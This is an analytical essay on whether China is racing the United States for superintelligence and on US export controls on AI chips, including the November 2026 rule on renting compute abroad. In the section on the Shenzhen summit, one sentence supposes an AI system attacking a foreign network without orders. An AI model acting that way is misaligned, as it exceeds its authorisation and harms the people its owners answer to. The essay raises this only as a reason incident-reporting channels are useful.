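China's main blueprint for AI, the AI Plus initiative, aims to spread the technology through the economy. According to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, the initiative's most urgent goals are to raise growth and cope with an ageing population, and it does not mention AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 mentions AGI only in a promise to explore ways of developing it. China's top economic planning body has compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, all technologies that benefit a country when they are widely used. Beijing has also made no concerted move to bring the country's compute under central control.

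Chinese developers spend far less than American ones. Zhipu AI, one of the firms that openly pursue AGI, has raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone has put $13 billion into OpenAI. The comparison is a little unfair, since a large company such as Alibaba can pay for research out of its own revenue. Kwan Yee Ng of Concordia AI, a safety consultancy in Beijing, told Transformer that betting everything on ever more compute would make no sense for laboratories with few advanced chips and less capital. If that is why they spend less, they might behave differently with more chips. A state's intentions include what it would do in other circumstances, which cannot be inferred from present spending.

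Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher on AI risk, argues in *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2026) that the story of a race to superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". He and three co-authors developed the point in *When the Chips Are Down* (2026), which traces how technology companies have used the story to get the policies they wanted. The Transformer article by one of the co-authors draws on that research and follows the story through newspaper advertisements, congressional testimony, lobbying campaigns, and the money and careers that link companies to government.

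The Biden and Trump administrations both wanted to beat China in AI, but they pursued that goal with different policies. Biden's tried to deny China advanced chips, while Trump's turned to removing regulations and selling American technology as widely as possible. OpenAI's submission on Trump's AI plan mentioned China more than 30 times and used the rivalry to argue for looser copyright rules on training data, among other things. As early as 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs the company, reportedly warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch.

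This history is a good reason to distrust companies' claims, much as the missile gap was a reason to distrust air force estimates of Soviet missiles, but it does not show that the claims are wrong. Missile makers would have profited whether or not the gap was real, and studies of American lobbying mostly produce evidence about American lobbyists. Chinese officials' plans and funding are better evidence, and on these the researchers have a fairly strong case about the state.

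Rendall and colleagues reach a similar conclusion in a review of the literature on AI and international relations. They do not see the secrecy or technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they judge that China, at least in public, is not obviously talking or acting as if it were trying to reach superintelligence first. They also doubt that Washington has consistently raced, since it has repeatedly loosened its limits on chip sales to China. Their evidence on China comes mainly from other Western analysts, so it gives Ó hÉigeartaigh little independent support.

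Their main contribution concerns the harm from guessing wrong. A country that races could lose or provoke a war. It could also win but be unable to control what it has built, a danger that earlier arms races did not pose. Suppose a government puts the harm from losing a race to superintelligence at 100. If it holds back, its expected loss is 100 times the probability that its rival is racing. Suppose also that racing removes this loss completely, an assumption generous to the case for racing, but adds an expected harm of *R*. Racing is then better only if the probability exceeds *R*/100. A three per cent chance that China is racing would justify joining in if *R* were 2, but even a 25 per cent chance would not if *R* were 30.

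The worst-case assumption looks prudent only to someone who thinks racing carries almost no risk. Aschenbrenner answers that a comfortable lead would let the United States slow down and work on safety when it mattered most. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes that China would let the United States pull ahead without attacking, and that the United States would use its lead to work on safety, which they doubt the present administration would do.

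Some evidence suggests that China is racing for superintelligence. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu AI and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Rendall and colleagues cite an NBC News report from October 2025 that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) reported that a White House memo had accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI from American companies. Theft on that scale would help China whether it was racing for superintelligence or wanted good, cheap models for its factories.

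China also has an institute devoted to AGI, the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence. Its head, Zhu Songchun, doubts that larger language models will lead to AGI and thinks a true AGI must be able to act in the physical world. Transformer cites such views as a sign that China is not in the race Americans imagine, but they could also support the opposite conclusion. If Chinese leaders came to agree with Zhu, putting AI into robots and factories would be their route to AGI, and an outsider could hardly distinguish this from AI Plus.

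### The view from Beijing

Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025 opens by declaring that "the United States is in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI. The plan came out a few days before the World AI Conference in Shanghai, which Samm Sacks of the think tank New America attended. A Chinese participant at one meeting there said the opening line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety rules. This is only one remark, but it illustrates how the security dilemma could work inside a government, with talk of dominance in Washington weakening the officials in Beijing who would prefer restraint.

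In public, Chinese officials describe American fears as a pretext. When the US agencies published their 2025 threat assessment, Chinese embassy spokesman Liu Pengyu accused Washington of having long "hyped up" the China threat to preserve its military hegemony, according to StratNews Global's *China Remains Top Military, Cyber Threat To U.S*. Before the two presidents met in September 2026, Chinese state media and commentators claimed the Trump administration had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. Asia Times (2026) reports that they also expected tighter American controls and thought these would only push Chinese firms towards self-sufficiency.

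Some Americans are just as suspicious of Chinese offers of talks. When Senator Bernie Sanders appeared with two Chinese scientists to call for cooperation on AI rules, the head of a lobby group funded by Meta accused China of running a propaganda campaign to stop Americans building data centres. Yarhi-Milo found that Cold War hawks could dismiss even a large Soviet sacrifice as a trick, and these offers involved no sacrifice. Embassy statements and state media are poor evidence of what Chinese leaders privately believe, but they show what Chinese readers are told about American motives.

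Trump and Xi Jinping have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Their May summit in Beijing produced few major deals, and the Heritage Foundation judged in *Predictability Without Breakthrough* (2026) that the strategic competition had not changed. A more hopeful commentary from Fudan University in Shanghai (2026) said the meeting had brought AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks.

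In Washington in September, the two leaders set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) notes that the White House did not define an incident. The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", the name Trump prefers. *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, kept to "artificial intelligence". Calling all AI "super intelligence" blurs the distinction between superintelligence and other AI, so that a Chinese plan to put AI into hospitals would be described as a plan to spread superintelligence.

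Neither the dialogue nor the channel limits what either country may build. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, warned that the talks must not "drift toward global governance", and Trump was reluctant to add safeguards that might endanger the American lead. Before the next summit, Bessent told a New York audience that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) also reports that Bessent warned against illusions about the two countries' differences.

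The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control, but does not mention a military pledge. The two governments may only have chosen to publicise different things. Still, a promise that only one side has described is weak, and an outsider would struggle to check whether a human had approved a strike.

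None of this is a costly signal, because a government bent on reaching superintelligence first could hold talks and open an incident channel without slowing down. The channel could still be useful to rivals who distrust each other. If an AI system attacked a foreign network without orders, its owners could say so before the other side retaliated. The Shenzhen pledge concerns the military use of AI and does not address the contest for superintelligence. Bessent himself insisted that it had nothing to do with competition and that American laboratories must keep their lead.

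### Would a race look different?

China might be racing, or it might only be spreading AI through its economy. An observation helps settle which only if it is more likely in one case than in the other. The table lists what an outsider should expect to see in each case.

| Observable | China is racing for superintelligence | China is only spreading AI |
|---|---|---|
| Compute spending | High, with much of it in a few huge training sites | High, with much of it in sites that serve users |
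| Secrecy | Leading laboratories stop publishing and the state guards their staff | Firms publish models to win users and keep some trade secrets |
| Central direction of laboratories | The state pools chips and researchers | Many firms compete while ministries promote adoption |
| Leaders' statements | Reassuring abroad, perhaps blunter in orders to officials | Reassuring abroad, with orders about growth and adoption |

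Total spending on compute is poor evidence of a race to superintelligence, because running AI for a large population also takes enormous numbers of chips. How the chips are used would be more revealing, but it is harder to observe. Bessent has noted that Chinese buyers have ordered few of the American H200 chips they are allowed to purchase, as China tries to develop its own. A country hoping to reach superintelligence within a year or two would probably buy whatever chips it could get. A country preparing for a longer contest, or one with no interest in superintelligence, might forgo American chips to build up its own chip industry.

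Openness is somewhat better evidence that China is not racing. DeepSeek released its R1 model for anyone to download, which it would be unlikely to do if it saw the model as a weapon. But a firm that is behind may give its models away to win users and still keep its next one private. Secrecy would not prove a race either, since OpenAI and Anthropic keep their best models closed for commercial reasons. An analyst who treated Chinese openness as a cover for a hidden project would be repeating Team B's mistake with Soviet submarine detection.

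The best single piece of evidence that the Chinese state is not racing to build superintelligence is that it has not pooled the country's advanced chips under central direction. A country short of chips and in a hurry would be unlikely to leave them scattered among dozens of competing firms. This is much weaker evidence about the firms themselves. American laboratories are pursuing superintelligence without a government programme to direct them, and DeepSeek or Alibaba could do the same.

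Leaders' statements to foreigners are nearly useless for judging whether a country is racing. Xi, for example, would call for human control of AI either way. Instructions to China's own officials are more useful. Ministries and provinces act on documents such as AI Plus, so a government that wrote one to deceive foreigners would also misdirect its own bureaucracy. Even blunt statements can mislead. Trump has written "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" while allowing Nvidia to sell China chips that would help it compete.

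Suppose an analyst starts with a 20 per cent chance that China is racing, or odds of 1 to 4. She thinks the lack of pooled compute is half as likely if China is racing as if it is not, so the odds fall to 1 to 8, or about 11 per cent. If she treated all four observables as independent and gave them the same weight, the odds would fall to 1 to 64, or less than two per cent. That would be far too confident, because a government hiding a race would try to make all four look innocent.

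A training site large enough to matter is hard to hide because it needs buildings, power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. The photographs would not, however, show what the chips inside were computing.

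## Export controls on AI chips

Since outsiders cannot see what a chip is computing, a government that sells chips to a rival must either trust the buyer's account of its plans or limit what the buyer can get. For decades the United States relied mainly on end-use controls, which restrict sales according to who will use an item and for what. *Dual-Use Security Dilemma and the U.S.-China AI Technology Race* (Kot, 2025) traces the policy to the 1990s, when officials approved sales of dual-use goods to China for civilian purposes and refused those that would directly and significantly strengthen its armed forces. In 2015, US officials stopped Intel from supplying several Chinese supercomputing centres that they linked to nuclear weapons work, but other Chinese customers could still buy the same processors.

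In a speech in September 2022, Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, said the United States had to keep as large a lead as possible in the most advanced chips. It had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its rivals in important technologies. A lead is a comparison of capabilities, so the new aim did not depend on what China intended to do with the chips. On 7 October, the Commerce Department announced that exporters would need licences to send China advanced chips or the equipment to make them.

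The department justified the controls by stating that the Chinese army was using supercomputers to design and test weapons, including nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen later said that the controls were not designed to stifle China's economic modernisation. Many observers doubted this, and one industry expert told the New York Times that five years earlier such rules would have looked like an act of war. But even if Yellen was sincere, the limits would have been broad, because an official who wants to slow only the army but cannot tell its purchases from a shopping site's has to restrict both.

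### Telling civilian from military buyers

Kot's Oxford thesis explains how officials came to think they could not distinguish civilian from military uses of chips. Jervis had asked whether an observer can tell offensive weapons from defensive ones. Kot asks the same about civilian and military uses of a technology, and argues that the answer depends on the country as well as the technology. The same chip is therefore easier to judge in some countries than in others. One factor is how far private firms must serve the state, because a government that controls its firms can make them hand over their technology. The other is how closely the civilian and military industries work together. If they share suppliers and research, a civilian advance is likely to reach the military even if nobody orders it to.

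On this account, Xi Jinping's efforts to integrate business, science and the military made American end-use checks unworkable, so Washington restricted China's access to the capability itself. In terms of Singer's formula, officials could no longer estimate each buyer's intent, so they set intent at 1, its maximum, for the whole country.

Part of Kot's evidence comes from the Entity List, the US list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Kot follows the list from 1997 and records a rise in Chinese entries between May 2019, when Washington added the telecoms company Huawei, and March 2025. The rise is consistent with Kot's argument but is a weak test of it. Officials add organisations by name, so it also shows that they were still trying to sort buyers one by one. The list would have grown in the same way if Washington had simply become more afraid of China's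 strength.

Kot acknowledges that a study of one country cannot show how far the theory applies elsewhere. Israel would be a useful comparison, because its technology firms have close ties to its army, yet the United States has not treated it as it treats China. When civilian and military uses are hard to separate, exporting countries seem to impose broad restrictions mainly on countries they already regard as rivals. If so, judgements about intent still matter, but officials make them about countries instead of companies.

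Paul Triolo, a technology policy analyst, rejects the premise in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control*, arguing that the companies building China's most advanced models are civilian and have little or no connection with the army. That may be true, but Kot's concern is what the state could make those companies do. When companies publish their models, as DeepSeek does, the army can also download them without having to compel anyone.

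### What the performance limit measures

The October 2023 version of the chip rule gives each chip a score:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bit length

The bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip works with. Longer numbers take more work, so including the bit length allows a fair comparison between chips that calculate at different precisions. A data-centre chip that scores 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China.

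| Nvidia chip | Trillion operations per second | Bit length | Score | Share of the 4,800 limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| H200 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 3.3 times |
| H20 | 148 | 16 | about 2,400 | half |

The export limit on AI chips is based almost entirely on capabilities rather than intentions. The calculation does not include the buyer's plans, and the only fact about the buyer that matters is its location in China, so a hospital in Shanghai and a missile laboratory in Sichuan face the same limit.

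US officials had to guess which chip capability mattered. Under the 2022 rule, a chip needed a licence only if it had a processing-performance score of at least 4,800 and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia slowed the H100's connections but kept its processing speed, and sold the new version in China as the H800. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. The 2023 rule dropped the connection-speed test and added one for performance per square millimetre, to stop firms from getting round the limit with clusters of small chips.

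Nvidia then built the H20 to pass the new tests. It calculates more slowly than the H100 but moves data to and from its memory faster, and the score doesn't include memory speed. Memory speed matters most for inference, which means running a trained model. As models began to reason at length before answering, inference became more valuable, and this raised the H20's value. Weapons analysts had a similar measurement problem in the 1950s, when they counted bombers and long-range missiles while Moscow was building shorter-range missiles.

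### Four years of reversals

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. Triolo writes that officials saw it as the last hardware chokepoint, because AI systems that act for their users depend on inference. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August it agreed to allow the sales in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. By then Chinese regulators were discouraging firms from buying the chips. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell the far more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers, with 25 per cent of the proceeds going to the United States. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) reports that a January 2026 rule put such sales under case-by-case review, with conditions on security and supply.

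| Date | Decision | What a sale depended on |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Licences for advanced chips | Processing and connection speed, and country |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits | Processing speed and density, and country |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20 | Memory and connection speed, and country |
| July–August 2025 | H20 sales resume | A licence and 15 per cent of revenue |
| December 2025–January 2026 | H200 sales allowed | An approved customer, other conditions and 25 per cent of proceeds |
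| November 2026 | Licences to supply Chinese firms through data centres abroad | The user's home country, the amount of compute and, in one case, its purpose |

Within eight months, the US government went from blocking a chip that scored 2,400 to permitting one that scored 15,800. The change was in Washington, where the administration had come to put more weight on selling American technology. China had not become less capable or noticeably friendlier.

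### The November 2026 rule

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could still rent one abroad. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, the Singapore-based cloud company Megaspeed used billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips to build data centres across Southeast Asia and sold the computing power to large Chinese technology firms. Buying chips through a foreign subsidiary was already prohibited. Liu (2026) reports in *What does Washington's latest AI chip guidance mean for Chinese tech firms?* that lawyers saw June's American guidance on such purchases as a clarification more than a new restriction.

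The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed most of the rental route. The bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, put the rule on public display on 16 November, and it took effect on 19 November. Exporters now need a licence if they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant volume of compute to a company based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo, or to a foreign subsidiary of such a company. Data centres that already serve these customers have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence.

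Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that "significant" means a combined score above 12,000,000, or about 760 H100s. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s would have scored about 32 million. The rule adds together a customer's chips at connected sites, so operators cannot avoid the limit by splitting the chips between sites. If two linked data centres each give a Chinese firm 500 H100s, each scores 7.9 million, and the rule counts 15.8 million. A firm could still rent smaller amounts from unconnected providers, which would be enough for many experiments but a poor way to train one very large model.

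The bureau calls this an end-use control, though the rule depends little on what the user plans to do. It largely uses the location of a company's headquarters as a proxy for the company's intentions. The main exception is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what shoppers or social media users see, which the bureau says do not pose the same threat. This exception is again difficult to apply, because an operator has to find out whether a customer is using chips to recommend videos or to train a language model. The bureau will also review licence applications case by case, which lets officials ask about plans.

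The rule also requires licences for advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that someone will divert them. American companies are exempt if the exporter files reports. Another provision makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use foreign factories such as those of the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC.

The bureau fears that China could use rented compute to build models that help with weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation. Triolo argued in 2025 that no Chinese firm with military links would put sensitive data on foreign machines, and that no government would allow it to. He is probably right about sensitive data, but a company could train a general model abroad on harmless text and bring it home, where the army could adapt it on its own computers.

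Beijing objected the day after the rule appeared. A foreign ministry spokesman called the rule economic coercion and an attempt to suppress China's high-tech industries, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). The commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted and said the rule departed from what the two presidents had agreed, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). In these statements, neither ministry accepted that the United States had a real security concern.

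### Do the controls work?

Supporters of export controls argue that compute limits what any user can do, whatever the user wants. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, makes this argument and proposes that governments guard advanced AI chips much as they guard the material for nuclear weapons. Chips are physical objects that few companies can make, so a government can track them more easily than ideas or computer code. It can do this without knowing whether a buyer is a peaceful firm, a thief or an army.

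Controls on AI chips are only partly comparable to controls on nuclear material, because the chips are used mostly for civilian work. Restricting them affects hospitals and factories as well as any weapons programme. Highly enriched uranium has few civilian uses, so most countries lose little without it. Chip controls also become less effective as better algorithms get more out of the same hardware.

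Chinese firms appear to be short of compute. *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout* (Chan, 2026) reports that Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors the November rule "sets everyone back in China" and would probably delay the company's next models. Executives have little reason to tell shareholders about delays they do not expect, so this is better evidence than an official's speech. In the same month, Nvidia said it was no longer shipping the H200 to China. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports that American AI companies are also cracking down on other methods that Chinese developers have used to build their models.

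The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated in October that overseas data centres could provide about a third of China's AI compute by the end of 2027. If Chinese firms lost all of that, they would have to increase their remaining supply by half to make up for it.

Critics of the controls point to DeepSeek, which released strong models in late 2024 and early 2025. Triolo takes its success as proof that Chinese firms are hard to slow down, and adds that Schmidt himself has more or less admitted that the controls failed. But the H800 chips DeepSeek used were legal to export to China until October 2023, so its V3 model mostly shows that the 2022 rule had a loophole. A better argument for the critics is that China is years behind in chips but only months behind in models. Rented chips may partly explain why the gap in models is smaller. If so, that gap should widen over the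 next year or two, and if it does not, the case for controls will look much weaker.

Smuggling also weakens the controls, though nobody knows by how much. In a 2025 report published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. That range is wide enough to cover both a minor problem and a serious failure of the controls. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee on 3 December 2026 that he now believes people are smuggling computers containing his company's chips (PBS News, *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony*, 2026).

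The main objection to the controls is that they push China to build the independent chip industry that Washington fears. China wanted such an industry long before 2022 and set up a national fund for it in 2014. But the controls changed the incentives of its private companies, which had preferred Nvidia's chips and had little reason to help a weaker domestic supplier improve. Lau now expects all Chinese firms to rely on domestic chips in the long run, and thinks the industry is progressing very fast. Alibaba's chief executive has called the company's new Zhenwu V900 the most powerful AI chip in China.

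Chinese firms have found it harder to raise output. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, while Nvidia sells millions. Kessler was defending his own agency's controls, and the figure is now old, but Chinese firms probably would not have rented so many chips abroad if they could have bought enough good ones at home.

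Whether the controls are worth it depends partly on how long they hold China back. Suppose, with invented numbers, that without controls China would have 100 units of compute, growing by 50 per cent a year. Controls cut this to 67 units but make Chinese firms invest more in domestic chips, so that compute grows by 75 per cent a year. After a little over two and a half years, China has as much compute as it would have had without controls, and from then on it has more. If the controls raise growth only to 55 per cent, catching up takes about 12 years.

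Someone who expects superintelligence within two years could favour controls even in the first case, while someone who expects a long commercial contest would probably oppose them. Much of the disagreement over chips is therefore about how soon AI will matter most. Triolo also warns that if Beijing came to believe American firms were close to AGI using chips from Taiwan, it might move against the island when it otherwise would not have.

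### What Beijing can infer

Chinese officials also have to judge whether Washington wants to slow the Chinese army or hold back the whole economy. The sale of H200s and the exemption for recommender systems are hard to reconcile with a plan to hold back the economy. But Washington's quarter share of the proceeds makes its military reasons look less sincere, since a government would be unlikely to sell a chip for a commission if it thought the chip would help an enemy build nuclear weapons. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, gave another motive in July 2025 when he said he wanted Chinese developers to become addicted to American technology, which gave Chinese planners good reason to be wary of buying.

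American policy may not reflect a single intention. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), unusually stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule. Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, told the Wall Street Journal that this meant the Commerce Department had resisted the rule until the White House forced the department to publish it. Bessent had already accused Commerce of obstructing the Treasury for months.

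The split among American officials over chip sales gives Beijing a reason to discount American intentions altogether. Even if the officials who favour sales are sincere, they may lose the next argument, and China would need many years to build a new chip industry. A concession that Washington can withdraw within weeks is a weak signal of peaceful intent, however generous it looks. The safe course for Beijing is to plan for what Washington could do, which is to cut off supply at short notice. China would then be judging the United States by its capabilities, which may help explain why the Chinese authorities used customs and guidance to companies to hold back purchases of the H200.

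The bureau's licensing decisions under the November rule should be better evidence of US intentions than the rule's wording. The official explanation will be easier to believe if the bureau lets Chinese companies rent chips abroad to serve their customers and refuses only large training runs. If it refuses nearly everything, Chinese officials who already call the policy containment will have much stronger evidence for that claim.
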